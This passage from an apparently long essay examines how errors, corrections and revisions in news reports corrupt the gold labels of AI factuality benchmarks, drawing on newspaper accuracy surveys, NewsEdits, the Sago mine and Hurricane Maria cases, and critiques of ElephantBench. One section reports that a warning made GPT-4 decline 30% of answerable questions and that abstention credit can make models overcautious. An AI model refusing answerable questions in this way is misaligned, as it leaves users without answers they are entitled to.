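Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the results. The company says in *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* that it helps produce benchmarks, model judges and training data, and in *Expert-in-the-Loop* it invites AI developers who need such data to contact it. It charges a monthly fee for evaluations, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), and its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with all four chatbots in the test. HumanX's conference biography of Forum AI's chief executive, *Campbell Brown*, lists AI labs among the company's customers.

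A company in this position benefits when chatbots appear to need expert correction, but it also has reason not to offend potential customers. Neither incentive shows that the scores are wrong. Outside fact-checkers could test the scores by labelling a random sample of each model's claims without knowing which model made them or how the judge had labelled them. The sample would have to include many claims the judge accepted, because any false claims it missed would be among those.

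## How often news reports are wrong or revised

Even a perfect grader would mark some true answers wrong if the gold labels came from false reports. Journalism researchers have studied errors in newspapers since the 1930s, mostly by asking the people who appear in the stories. More recently, computer scientists have compared successive versions of online articles. These studies found that errors and revisions are both common, but they don't directly measure the share of gold labels that are false.

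### Accuracy surveys

In an accuracy survey, researchers send a published story to someone it quotes or mentions and ask what is wrong with it. Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota ran the first one in 1936, using 1,000 items from three Minneapolis newspapers. According to a table Stray reproduces on a journalism blog, the results cover 591 stories, 46% of which had at least one error. The seven later American surveys in the table found errors in 41% to 61% of stories.

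The largest of these, published in 2005 by Scott Maier of the University of Oregon, covers 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers and drew 3,287 replies. Like most researchers since the late 1960s, Maier distinguished factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, from subjective errors, where the story is technically correct but misleading. Subjective errors include leaving out something essential, sensationalising, and overstating a scientific finding. The people who replied found factual errors in 48% of the stories and subjective errors in 46.5%. They found at least one of the two in 61%, so about 34% had both.

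US newspapers' accuracy may have changed little in the 70 years between Charnley's study, which found an error rate of 46%, and Maier's, which found 61%. Subjective errors have been a separate category only since 1967, and Maier's rate for factual errors alone is close to Charnley's overall rate. The European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) nevertheless treats the higher overall rate as a sign that US journalists had become less accurate.

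*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the survey with regional newspapers in both countries, using stories from 2008.

| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Stories sent out | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 3,287 (68%) | 504 (50%) | 154 (15%) |
| Stories with a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
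| Stories with a subjective error | 47% | 56% | 56% |

People who spot an error may be more likely to answer the questionnaire. In the extreme case, where nobody who ignored it had found a factual error, the rates would fall to 33% in the United States, 30% in Switzerland and 8% in Italy. The Swiss papers would then look slightly more accurate than the American ones. Porlezza and colleagues call the Italian results exploratory and warn against concluding that the European papers are less accurate.

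Many of the factual errors would not affect a benchmark question. The most common complaints about the US stories were misquotation (21% of stories) and a wrong headline (15%). Benchmark builders more often ask about numbers (wrong in 13% of stories), job titles (9%), names (3%) and dates (2%). Most of the factual errors were also minor, with an average severity of 2.8 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

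### Whether the sources are right

The people in a story often know the facts firsthand, but they also care how the story portrays them. When asked in the questionnaire what had caused the errors, they blamed the reporter's lack of understanding in about a quarter of the stories with errors. They blamed wrong information from a source in only 0.9% of the American cases and 1.7% of the Swiss ones, which seem implausibly low figures.

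A survey can also miss the source's own errors. In the invented warehouse fire, Monday's article gave a death toll of 12 because a fire officer had said so. If researchers had sent that officer the article the next morning, the officer would have confirmed the number. Personal ties can hide errors too, since Blankenburg, who surveyed two West Coast newspapers in the late 1960s, found that people were less critical of reporters they knew.

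Reporters often reject sources' complaints of error. In a 1982 study, Tillinghast found so little agreement between reporters and sources that many supposed errors seemed to be differences of opinion. In 1979, Kocher and Shaw had proposed avoiding this problem by comparing stories with official records chosen in advance, but most statements in a news story have no corresponding official record.

In a 2009 study of Irish newspapers, described by Porlezza and colleagues, researchers surveyed news sources and also checked newspaper items themselves. Only 3.4% of the 134 sources who replied rated the errors they had found as serious or very serious. But the researchers found at least one error in 29 of the 54 items they checked (54%). The sample is small, but it suggests that the high error rates don't come only from aggrieved sources.

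Most of these surveys cover local stories in regional newspapers, but benchmark builders rely heavily on the BBC, large national papers and news agencies. The Swiss and Italian samples left out agency stories. In a German study from 1999, Baerns found that about 90% of agency news was correct, and that newspapers repeated the errors in the rest. Breiden found in 2002 that most factual errors in German agency reports based on press releases were already in the press releases. An error shared by all the articles behind a benchmark question may therefore have started outside the newsroom.

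There is less evidence about other media. NewsLab's *They identified someone else with my name on the screen* describes a survey of local television news in Cleveland, in which people rated stories fairly highly for factual accuracy but were more critical of their overall accuracy. Some newer research doesn't depend on sources. *Measuring Media Accuracy* (Soroka, 2023) introduces a series of essays, including one on linking news coverage to separate data about events. That approach would suit benchmark builders better, because it tests a report against evidence from outside the newsroom.

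### Few errors lead to a correction

Newspapers correct few of their mistakes, so a builder who waits a few weeks and drops every question based on a corrected article would still miss most of the flawed articles. In a follow-up study, Maier measured how often ten US dailies corrected their errors. According to Slate, about 69% of 3,600 sources replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or just under 2%. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

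One reason newspapers correct so few errors is that they often don't hear about them. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that only about one in ten sources who found an error had told the newspaper. Many of the rest thought the error too trivial, while others expected a complaint to achieve nothing or feared that the paper would retaliate. Corrections were rare even when sources complained. Newspapers ran four corrections for the 130 stories whose sources had complained (3.1%) and 19 for the other 1,090 (1.7%). With numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

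Maier relied on the sources' judgment of what was wrong, so some of the complaints may have been mistaken. Even if half of them were, the newspapers would have corrected fewer than 4% of the stories that really had errors. NewsWatch's *New revelation* (2007) reports Maier's conclusion that inviting corrections and printing them in a regular place is not enough.

These figures come from printed newspapers about 20 years ago. The share of errors that get fixed may be higher now, because an editor can fix an online story in seconds. But the editor can also fix it without telling readers, which Craig Silverman, who writes about media errors, calls "scrubbing". A test builder who looks only for correction notices would miss those changes, and would have to save each article repeatedly and compare the copies to find them.

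### Comparing versions of an article

For *NewsEdits*, Spangher, Ren and colleagues (2022) assembled 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million English and French articles, dating from 2006 to 2021, from 22 outlets in the United States, Britain and Canada. The versions come from NewsSniffer and DiffEngine, two tracking projects that save a new copy when the text at a web address changes. In a technical report on the same collection, also titled *NewsEdits*, Spangher and May (2021) point out that the copies show only what outlets published, not their internal drafts.

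The largest part of the collection is 1,244,490 versions of 307,616 BBC articles, or about four per article. BBC stories also supplied the gold labels in the two-week chatbot test. Outlets known for breaking news, such as the Associated Press and *The New York Times*, typically updated an article in less than two hours. A benchmark builder who downloads an article once, on the day it appears, may therefore get a version that the outlet soon replaces.

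To find out what had changed, the researchers had to pair each sentence with its counterpart in the next version. They measured how well a sentence *x* matched a sentence *y* with

Sim(*x*, *y*) = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ φ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

where |*x*| is the number of words in *x* and φ is the similarity in meaning between two words, calculated with a small language model. For each word in *x*, the program finds the most similar word in *y*, and then it averages the results. If the average is above a set threshold, the sentences count as a pair. The measure works in one direction only, so a short sentence that an editor merges into a longer one counts as edited rather than deleted. Two experts paired the sentences of 280 documents by hand. The researchers used half of this work to set the threshold and the other half to test the program, which reached an F1 score of 89.5%.

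By this count, outlets edited 17.6% of sentences between versions, added 6.8% and deleted 3.6%. These counts vary a good deal with the method. Spangher and May earlier counted 8.9 million changed sentences in the same collection, while the 2022 paper reports 26.6 million.

The 2022 paper also reports 14,301 corrections among the added sentences in a sample. In one, the outlet wrote that an earlier version "mistakenly said Rushbrook's car had been travelling at 140mph" when it crashed. The researchers found these notices by searching for words such as "was corrected", "clarification", "version" and "article". This search misses errors that outlets fixed without a notice, and it can pick up sentences that are not corrections. The researchers used a similar word list to find credits for contributing reporters, and one of their examples is instead an ordinary sentence about "reporting by The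 New York Times".

### Separating new facts from new wording

A revision to a news article may update a fact, such as a death toll, or only change the wording. For *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024), Spangher and colleagues hired 11 people with editing experience to label 9,200 pairs of sentences from 507 pairs of article versions. Factual edits include changes to events, new or altered quotes, newly released documents and corrections. Style edits change the wording or grammar, and narrative edits change the background, analysis or anecdotes. The researchers then trained a model on these labels and ran it on a much larger set of edits.

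| Type of edit | Factual | Style | Narrative | Factual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentences | 358,900 | 104 | 840,329 | 29.9% |
| Changed sentences | 102,499 | 644,243 | 411,292 | 8.9% |
| Deleted sentences | 21,671 | 6,088 | 330,039 | 6.1% |

The shares in the last column follow from the counts. For added sentences, for example, the share is

358,900 / (358,900 + 104 + 840,329) ≈ 29.9%

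A model assigned all these labels, and it was not very accurate. Its best F1 score for recognising factual edits was 59.4% on the journalists' test data. The table also leaves out edits that the model labelled "other" or attributed to wrongly paired sentences. If each of those edits had only one label, including them would lower the factual share to about 24% for added sentences and 7% for changed ones.

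The "factual" category is also broad. About 85% of the factual additions are quotes, which add to a story without changing what it had already reported. The model labelled only 3.1% of the added sentences and 4.8% of the changed ones as reflecting a new development in the events, the kind of edit most likely to make an earlier answer out of date. Factual edits were more common in stories about disasters (6.4% of edits) than in those about the environment (1.9%), in line with chatbots' weaker results on disaster questions.

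The model found 48 corrections among about 2.7 million edited, added and deleted sentences. The word search had found 14,301 in its sample, so the model must have missed nearly all of them, probably because it was trained on too few examples. Its labels do not show how common corrections are compared with updates.

### Predicting which facts will change

A test builder who wants stable gold labels has to guess which reported facts won't be revised. People can do this to some extent. In the 2022 study, five journalists read short articles and predicted whether the outlet would publish another version. Their F1 score was 80.1%, slightly better than the best model's 77.6%. Unlike the journalists, that model was given the number of versions the article had already gone through. Without that information, the best model scored 66.0%.

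Predicting which sentence will change is much harder. *NewsEdits 2.0* had a former journalist read single sentences and predict which would receive a factual update. The journalist's F1 score was 41.2% on the sentences that were updated. A model trained for the task scored 25.4% when given the whole article, and GPT-4, without special training, scored 15.4%. These results are from 2024, and newer models may do better. Scores on this task are also limited because an editor may never update a sentence that has gone out of date.

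Some sentences contain clues that they may later be updated. Spangher and colleagues read 100 sentences and found a recent event in 50% of those that later received a factual update, but in only 8% of the others. Statistics appeared in 28% of the updated sentences and 8% of the others. The sentences that their model ranked as most likely to change included "There are no immediate reports of casualties" and "His trial has not yet started." Of the model's most confident predictions, 74% were right.

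They then tested whether such predictions could stop a chatbot from giving outdated answers. GPT-4 received a sentence from the old version of an article and a question about it, and could either answer or say that it lacked up-to-date information. The questions were divided into three sets by whether their answers were meant to be still current, possibly outdated or probably outdated. A separate run of GPT-4 compared the old and new sentences and judged whether GPT-4 should have answered.

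| What GPT-4 was told | Declined "safe" questions | Declined "probably outdated" questions | Right choice, "safe" | Right choice, "probably outdated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 55.9% | 38.8% |
| The sentence might go out of date | 30.0% | 98.8% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| Predicted chance of an update | 10.6% | 95.9% | 59.4% | 67.1% |
| Whether an update really came | 12.4% | 94.1% | 57.6% | 66.5% |

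Spangher and colleagues' predictions worked as well as knowing the outcome, as they emphasise, but a general warning worked nearly as well on the probably outdated questions. The percentages fit 170 questions in each set, so compared with the warning, the predictions improved only about four of GPT-4's choices in that set. The predictions helped mainly by getting GPT-4 to decline fewer of the safe questions.

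The question sets were also less distinct than their names suggest. Without a warning, GPT-4 always answered, so its score in the top row is the share of questions it was right to answer. That share was only 55.9% for the supposedly safe questions and 8.8% for the possibly outdated ones, which was lower than for the probably outdated ones. The experiment shows that a warning makes a model more cautious, but it is weak evidence that the model can tell which facts will last.

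### The errors a newspaper corrects

Revision histories show that a sentence changed, but seldom why the old one was wrong. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text and Its Application*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) instead sorted 234 published corrections from 2020 to 2023 by type of error. All three researchers are from Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper company that issued the corrections.

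| Type of error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name of a person, place or organisation | 57 | Washington State for Oregon State |
| Wrong written character with the same sound | 23 | a manager's surname |
| Other wrong word | 41 | sales for operating profit |
| Wrong value with the same number of digits | 29 | 30 million yen for 35 million |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 for June 2021 |
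| Wrong number of digits | 15 | two tons for 20,000 tons |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | per barrel for per gallon |
| Wrong phrase | 30 | "imposed sanctions on Deloitte" for "criticized KPMG" |
| Grammatical error | 4 | "11th 1st" for 1 November |

Wrong names and numbers account for 136 of the 234 corrections (58%), not counting names with a mistaken character. Benchmarks often test these details. However, the corrections don't show the overall error rate, because they include only errors that someone noticed and the newspaper agreed to correct. They may leave out a misleading account of a meeting, for example, which is harder to prove and fix than a wrong company name.

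Iwamoto and colleagues also examined 620 wrong answers in two collections of chatbot errors. Only one involved a mistaken character, a wrong number of digits or a wrong unit. Chatbots more often gave another plausible name or a different number of the same length. If that holds for news questions, a chatbot is unlikely to answer "two tons" instead of "20,000 tons" independently. If a benchmark article contains that error and a chatbot gives the same wrong figure, the chatbot has probably found the article or a copy of it.

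Having a model check the articles before they are used in a test may not work well without web search. In the same study, GPT-5.4 tried to mark wrong words in newspaper text without looking anything up. Its F1 score was 52.0% on errors that a program had inserted, but only 16.9% on 147 errors that Nikkei had actually corrected. It did best on errors that conflicted with the surrounding text, but most real errors don't, because the wrong name or date is as plausible as the right one. With web search, a model could compare an article with other sources and would probably find more errors, but Iwamoto and colleagues did not test this.

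### Why these are not error rates for gold labels

An accuracy survey counts a whole story as wrong if it contains one error, while a gold label usually depends on a single detail. Suppose a story has *m* details that a question could ask about and an average of λ factual errors. If the builder picks a detail at random, the chance that it is wrong is about

*e* ≈ λ / *m*

The sources in Maier's study of corrections reported 2,615 factual errors in roughly 2,480 stories, or about 1.05 per story (λ). Nobody counted the details in each story, but the share of details that are wrong (*e*) would be about 5% if stories averaged 20 details and about 2% if they averaged 50. A survey that finds errors in half of all stories is therefore compatible with an answer key that is about 95% correct or better.

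The error rate for a given benchmark could be higher or lower than the surveys suggest. Builders avoid figures that are likely to change and rarely ask about headlines, which should lower the rate. But they also look for specific numbers and for details that few other outlets have reported, which are probably wrong more often than the main point of a story. A question that combines facts from several articles has more chances to include an error. The surveys also count misspellings that wouldn't affect an answer, and miss errors that the source never noticed. The program that writes the questions can also misread an accurate article and create a false label.

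A revision rate is even less informative about false labels, because an outlet can update a story ten times without ever being wrong, or leave a false story unchanged. In the warehouse fire, the coroner's finding appeared on Wednesday as a new article with its own web address. Unless an editor also changed Monday's article, a collection like *NewsEdits* would record no revision, even though the death toll in that article was wrong. Many of the edits that *NewsEdits* does record are new quotes or changes of wording that don't affect any gold label.

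To measure the rate directly, researchers would have to sample gold labels rather than stories and check them against evidence that does not come from the original article, such as court records, official statistics, company filings or later investigations. The checkers should answer each question without seeing the label or any model's answer. They should also record the kind of mismatch they find, because different kinds need different remedies. A label may contradict its own article, repeat the article's mistake, or have been true when the article was published but since gone out of date.

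Some labels will remain undecided because no independent evidence exists. If the checkers find that a share *f* of the sampled labels is false and cannot settle a share *u*, the sample's error rate lies between *f* and *f* + *u*. For example, if 15 of 500 labels are false and 25 are undecided, the error rate is between 3% and 8%. The 3% figure has a sampling margin of error of about 1.5 points. With a sample of 200, the number of human-checked questions in *LiveNewsBench*, that margin would be about 2.4 points, nearly as large as the 3%.

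The result also depends on when the check is done, because a week after the event the checkers would mostly find the same reports that the builder used. Repeating the check after a month and again after a year would show how many false labels are found only after a court, a coroner or a statistics office finishes its work.

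## What happens to a score when the reporting changes

A later report can overturn a gold label within hours of the first report or many months afterwards, as two American disasters illustrate.

### Twelve miners alive

On the morning of 2 January 2006, an explosion trapped 13 men in the Sago coal mine in West Virginia. By the following evening, rescuers had found one body. At 11:45 p.m., according to a company timeline published by Fox News, the command centre received a radio report that the other 12 were alive. The rescuers had been speaking through oxygen masks over a poor connection, and Time suggests that someone may have misheard them. The families heard the news through mobile phone calls, and around midnight they and the state's governor told reporters.

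Only one of the 12 was alive. Company officials learned that the first message was wrong within 20 minutes, according to PBS (2006), or 30, according to Time, but the public did not find out until about 3 a.m.

Many morning newspapers had gone to print by then. The Los Angeles Times' *Media Take Hard Look at What Went Wrong* reports that every printed copy of that day's *New York Times* carried the wrong story, and that only 147,000 of *The Boston Globe*'s 414,000 copies carried the final version with the deaths. The *Los Angeles Times* had three more hours because of the time difference, so it threw away 204,861 copies and printed a new front page.

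If a benchmark builder had used that morning's East Coast papers to ask how many of the 13 trapped miners survived, the gold label would have been 12, but the true answer is 1. The change in the reported number was a correction rather than an update, because nothing had changed in the mine between midnight and 3 a.m.

Using more articles would not have protected the test's builder from this error. ABC's *Nightline* waited for confirmation that its executive producer called "double, triple, quadruple sourced", and still wrongly reported the rescue. Its sources had probably all heard the same message, directly or secondhand.

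More careful wording would have helped. CJR's *How the Press Got the Sago Story Wrong* (2006) compares the opening sentences of two stories. *The Washington Post* stated as fact, without naming a source, that rescuers had found a dozen miners alive. *The New York Times* attributed the news to family members and a state official. A question about what the official had said would have had the same answer after 3 a.m., but it would have tested knowledge of the announcement rather than of the miners' fate.

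### From 64 deaths to 2,975

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. In the days after the storm, President Trump put the death toll at 16 (Hoyos and Mallin, 2018, *Death toll in Puerto Rico from Hurricane Maria officially raised to 2,975*). The island's government set the official toll at 64 in December. AP reported that it kept that figure into August 2018, even as it told Congress that 1,427 more people than usual had died between September and December. On 28 August a new study came out, and the governor raised the toll to 2,975 (Axios, 2018).

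The new number came from a new method. Officials had based the count of 64 on death certificates that linked a death to the storm. The government-commissioned study, George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, instead compared all deaths from September to February, whatever their cause, with the number a statistical model predicted for those months without a hurricane:

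excess deaths = observed − predicted = 16,608 − 13,633 = 2,975

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2,658 to 3,290. The prediction accounts for age, sex, season and a fall of about 8% in the population after the storm. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so ignoring the departures would have lowered the estimate.

The change was mainly a redefinition, but it also included an update and a correction. The study attributes 2,098 of the excess deaths to the months up to December and the other 877 to January and February, after the government had settled on a count of 64. The researchers found that many doctors did not know how to certify deaths after a disaster and that some were reluctant to mention the hurricane for fear of liability, so the count of 64 was probably too low even by its own definition.

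A benchmark built in the first days after Maria might have used 16 as the gold label for the death toll, and one built at the end of the year would have used 64. Waiting three days for later reports, as *LiveFact* does, would have been long enough to catch the correction for Sago but not for Maria. Builders who replace their questions every quarter would have dropped this one before the toll changed, and their published scores would never have reflected the new figure.

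The figure of 2,975 also depends on the method. A household survey in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had estimated 4,645 deaths a few months earlier. *Reviewing the Disparate Death Toll Estimates for Maria* (Weather Underground, 2018) points out that 2,975 is well within the survey's adjusted confidence interval, which runs from about 1,500 to nearly 10,000. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,650 more death certificates than in the same months a year earlier, without adjusting for the people who had left. It also cites a review that puts the excess at 3,000 to 3,500 deaths. A label of 2,975 is correct if the question asks for the official toll, but a question about how many people the hurricane killed needs a range.

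### How overturned labels can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions written from first reports, and later reports overturn 50 of the gold labels. Model A usually finds the later reports, while Model B always repeats the first ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 950 stable questions | 900 | 880 |
| Gave the later, correct answer on the other 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Repeated the first report on the other 50 | 5 | 50 |
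| Measured score | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| True score | 94.5% | 88.0% |

The test puts Model B ahead by 2.5 points, but Model A is really ahead by 6.5. For each model,

true score − measured score = *e*(*c* − *r*)

where *e* is the share of labels that later reports overturn, *c* is the share of those questions on which the model gives the later answer, and *r* is the share on which it repeats the first report. For Model A this is 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 4 points. For Model B it is 0.05 × (0 − 1), or −5 points. False labels can shift one model's score by at most *e*, but they can shift the gap between two models by up to 2*e*, which is 10 points here.

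Random errors would do much less harm. Suppose typing mistakes had turned the same 50 labels into values that no model would give. Model A would score 90.0% and Model B 88.0%. Both scores would be too low, but the order would be right, because every model would be marked wrong on those 50 questions. When a label comes from a mistaken first report, a model that repeats the mistake gains a mark and a model that has found the correction loses one.

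Adding questions doesn't solve this problem. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, Model B would still lead by 2.5 points, and the smaller margin of error would make the wrong ranking look more certain. About 23 overturned labels in 1,000, rather than 50, would be enough to reverse the order if the models' answering patterns stayed the same.

A real system could behave like Model B because it answers from memory after training on text from the week of the event, or because its search engine ranks a widely copied early story above a later one. Someone might also have limited its search to pages published before the test's release to keep it from finding the answer key. Developers who used such a test to choose between versions of a model would tend to pick the version that repeats first reports.

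The example is extreme because the two models behave so differently on the overturned questions. If Model B had also given the later answer on 45 of the 50, it would have scored 88.5%, and Model A would have stayed ahead. It is hard to say how much real models differ on such questions, because news benchmarks don't usually report scores on overturned labels separately. The closest measurements come from law, technical standards and science, where official corrections make it easy to tell the old version from the new.

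### Errors that outlive their correction

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched public datasets used to train language models for errors that an official body had since corrected. These errors included mistakes in the text of EU laws, confirmed errors in Internet standards, and retracted scientific papers.

| Dataset | Items searched for | Found uncorrected or retracted |
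|---|---|---|
| A collection of EU law | 2,082 errors | 1,989 (95.5%) |
| French and Italian web pages | 1,764 errors in EU law | at least 124 (7.0%) |
| A sample of English web pages | 2,321 errors in Internet standards | at least 60 (2.6%) |
| A collection of scientific papers | 38,422 retracted papers | about 12,200 (32%) |

The first figure is so high because the collection holds the laws as first published, and Gracia found none of the EU's separate correction notices in it. Many of the errors are trivial, but in a random sample of 100, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without the scope errors, the most debatable category, the count is 20. One of the serious errors, in the French version of a directive, set the minimum time for keeping certain records at one year instead of two. For the retracted papers, nothing in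 the collection mentioned the retraction in 79% of cases.

Gracia then wrote 59 questions about serious errors and put them to five models without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 70 matched the corrected text and 57 matched the original error. Another 167 matched neither, and in one the model said it did not know. Among the answers that matched either version, 45% gave the error. This is not evidence that models prefer the first version, because choosing between the two at random would give 50%.

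Further tests suggest that the models could not tell which version was newer. When Gracia showed them both texts together, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When Gracia dated each text and labeled it as the original or the correction, those four models chose the corrected one at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but the result suggests that search tools could help models a lot by showing dates and correction notices.

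These results also give a rough estimate of *c* − *r*. Llama 3.3 70B gave the corrected version on 17 of the 59 questions and the error on 10, a difference of 0.12. Qwen3 235B gave each version on 14, a difference of zero. No other pair among the five models was further apart. If 50 of 1,000 labels were overturned, the gap between these two models would shift by 0.6 points, compared with 9 points for Models A and B. If models answering news questions from memory behave the same way, overturned labels would reverse only very close rankings. The effect could be larger for models that search the web, since some may find the later report much more often than others.

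The study has several weaknesses. One AI model did nearly all the reading and judging, and a law student checked only some examples. Only 2 of the 60 errors in Internet standards remain under a stricter rule for dating the corrections. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. The study doesn't establish that the datasets caused the wrong answers either. A model trained on the EU law collection favoured the errors in 53.0% of cases, slightly less often than the general model it was built from (54.6%).

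News may also differ from law. The reversal at Sago was a major story, so anyone who searches for the disaster now will find the true outcome. A wrong job title in a local story is more like the error in the directive, because few people will write about the correction, if the newspaper prints one at all.

### Accounts that never converge

Sometimes no correction settles the matter, and sources continue to disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built the *ElephantBench* test from such cases. Of its 1,094 questions, 39.4% concern news and public information. Each question has at least two gold answers, and a model has to recall all of them without searching the web.

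The researchers began with web documents that a quality filter had rejected, because these contain many obscure facts. One language model looked for pairs of documents that gave incompatible values for the same detail, and another turned the pairs into 8,254 candidate questions. A third model searched the web for independent support for each value, and three of the researchers reviewed the results. The researchers told the models under test to state every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed. A model judge marked each response as complete, partial or failed. A response fails if it omits every gold answer or includes a clearly wrong one.

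| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 53.0% | 24.5% |

The best models nearly always gave at least one account but gave both only about half the time. On questions about news and public information, the 32 models gave complete answers only 22.7% of the time on average. Models were more likely to give both accounts when more web documents supported the less common one. This fits the idea that a model mostly retains the version that appeared most often in its training data, which may not be the latest or most accurate.

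The differences between the top three models are too small to matter. The 1,094 questions come from only 402 disagreements, so the margin of error is closer to 5 points than to the 3 points it would be if the questions were independent. At least ten questions ask for the worldwide death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, but their pairs of gold answers differ. A model that answers "between 50 and 100 million" gets full marks on some of them but partial credit where the gold answers are 20 million and 50 million.

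*ElephantBench* also assumes that both accounts deserve to be gold answers, which is not true for some of its questions. One of those published with *Blind Men and the Elephant* asks how many days passed, according to news reports, between Ariel Castro's sentencing and his suicide in prison. The gold answers are 33 and 35. An Ohio judge sentenced Castro, who had held three women captive in Cleveland, on 1 August 2013, and he died 33 days later, on 3 September. Counting both the first and the last day gives 34. To get 35, one has to count both and also use 4 September, the day after he died.

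The answer of 35 is therefore wrong, even though the test's makers count it as verified. A model that works out the dates and answers 33 gets only partial credit, and must also give the wrong number to get full marks.

A worse case is the set of questions about Barack Obama's birthplace, whose gold answers include both Honolulu, where he was born, and Mombasa, Kenya, which comes from a well-known conspiracy theory. A model that answers only "Mombasa" gets the same partial credit as one that answers only "Honolulu". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an account may "reflect source error or misinformation". Their web check established that a source supported each value but did not establish whether the value was true.

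Other disagreements are real or come from different definitions. The death toll of the Columbine school shooting is 13 or 15, for example, depending on whether one includes the two gunmen. Pan and colleagues had a model sort the disagreements by cause and compared the average share of complete answers:

| Cause of the disagreement | Complete answers |
|---|---|
| Different ways of measuring or estimating | 38.9% |
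| Different scope or definition | 30.5% |
| Changes over time, or unclear start and end points | 18.3% |
| Reports that directly contradict each other | 18.0% |

In the first two rows, a low score is a fair criticism of a model, because a good answer would often mention both figures. A low score is harder to interpret in the last row, where at most one account can usually be right. For example, when New Zealand's parliament first voted on same-sex marriage in 2012, one outlet reported 78 votes in favour and another reported 80. Pan and colleagues describe this as a corrected vote tally but still require both numbers. None of the 32 models gave both, and a model that knew only the corrected number would have lost marks.

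### What the remedies cost

Builders can deal with changes in the reporting in several ways. The table applies some of them to Models A and B.

| Treatment of the 50 overturned labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Accept either answer | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Remove the questions | 94.7% | 92.6% |
| Correct 30 of the labels | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Correct all 50 | 94.5% | 88.0% |

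Accepting several answers takes little work, and here it puts the models in the right order. But Model B still gets 50 marks for false answers, so Model A's lead is 2 points instead of 6.5. Accepting several answers suits the Hurricane Maria estimates, which rest on different but defensible methods, but not Castro's 35 days, so someone has to judge each disagreement before adding a second answer.

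Removing the questions whose answers have changed also puts the models in the right order, but the test then doesn't measure how models handle facts that change. The same is true when test builders exclude changeable answers from the start.

Giving a model credit for declining to answer, say half a mark, rewards it for admitting doubt. If Model A declined all 50 overturned questions, it would score 92.5%, still behind Model B. Under this rule, a model scores best by answering whenever its chance of matching the label is above one half. That chance can be high even if the answer is probably false. A model that doubted the first news from Sago, but expected the label to be 12, would have done best to answer 12.

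Credit for abstaining can also make models too cautious. In the *NewsEdits 2.0* experiment, a general warning about outdated information led GPT-4 to decline 30% of the questions it was supposed to answer. But giving no credit can encourage guessing. *ElephantBench* tells models to admit when they don't know an answer but marks "I don't know" as a failure, so a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining.

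Putting a date in the question keeps a dated label correct after an update, but not after a redefinition or correction. Hurricane Maria's death toll through the end of 2017 was 64 by the official count and 2,098 by the university's later estimate, so the question must also name the method. To allow for corrections, the question has to ask about the evidence available by the date, as in "How many miners had officials reported alive by midnight?" If it asks "How many miners were alive at midnight?", a label taken from those reports was false from the start.

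A label tied to early evidence no longer measures factuality, and it also takes extra work. The builder must save that evidence and keep later reports out of the model's search results, or tell the model which date to answer for. Otherwise, a model that finds the 3 a.m. report from Sago will lose a mark for a correct answer.

Official records can replace news where a public body keeps a reliable count, as parliaments do for votes. But they cover only a small part of the news, and they can be wrong. West Virginia's governor helped spread the false report from Sago, and the EU published the legal errors that Gracia studied. An official number can also be a worse label than a news estimate. In December 2017, when Puerto Rico's official toll was 64, *The New York Times* had already estimated 1,052 deaths, according to Weather Underground.

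Official bodies can also be slow to adopt one another's corrections. The US National Hurricane Center published its report on the storm, *Hurricane Maria* (Pasch, Penny and Berg, 2018), in April 2018. In February 2019, six months after Puerto Rico raised its death toll, the centre issued a new version that corrected some of the storm's coordinates. It did not revise the Puerto Rican death toll until January 2023. Someone who used the report to check a gold label in 2020 would not have found the new figure.

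The remaining option is to recheck the labels on a schedule, correct those that are wrong and publish a list of the changes. This makes the scores more accurate without leaving out difficult questions, but rechecking 1,000 questions once would take 250 hours if each check took 15 minutes. The timing also matters. A recheck the next day would have caught the error at Sago, but for Maria the builder would have had to check again after 11 months.

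Even a partial recheck can be worth doing. If the corrected labels were typical of the 50, correcting 14 would be enough to put Model A back in front. To save time, a builder could start with the questions on which models agree with each other but not with the label, as in *EvoBrowseComp*, and check some of the others at random.

A list of corrections helps only if people use it. Gracia cites earlier work in which corrections to a test dataset failed to reach the data used to train models, and old copies of a benchmark can also stay in circulation. A footnote on the first page of the National Hurricane Center's report gives the date of each version and what changed in it. Benchmark builders could do the same and also publish the models' original answers. Anyone could then mark those answers against the corrected labels without running the models again, which matters for a news test because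 the web pages a model searches change between runs.
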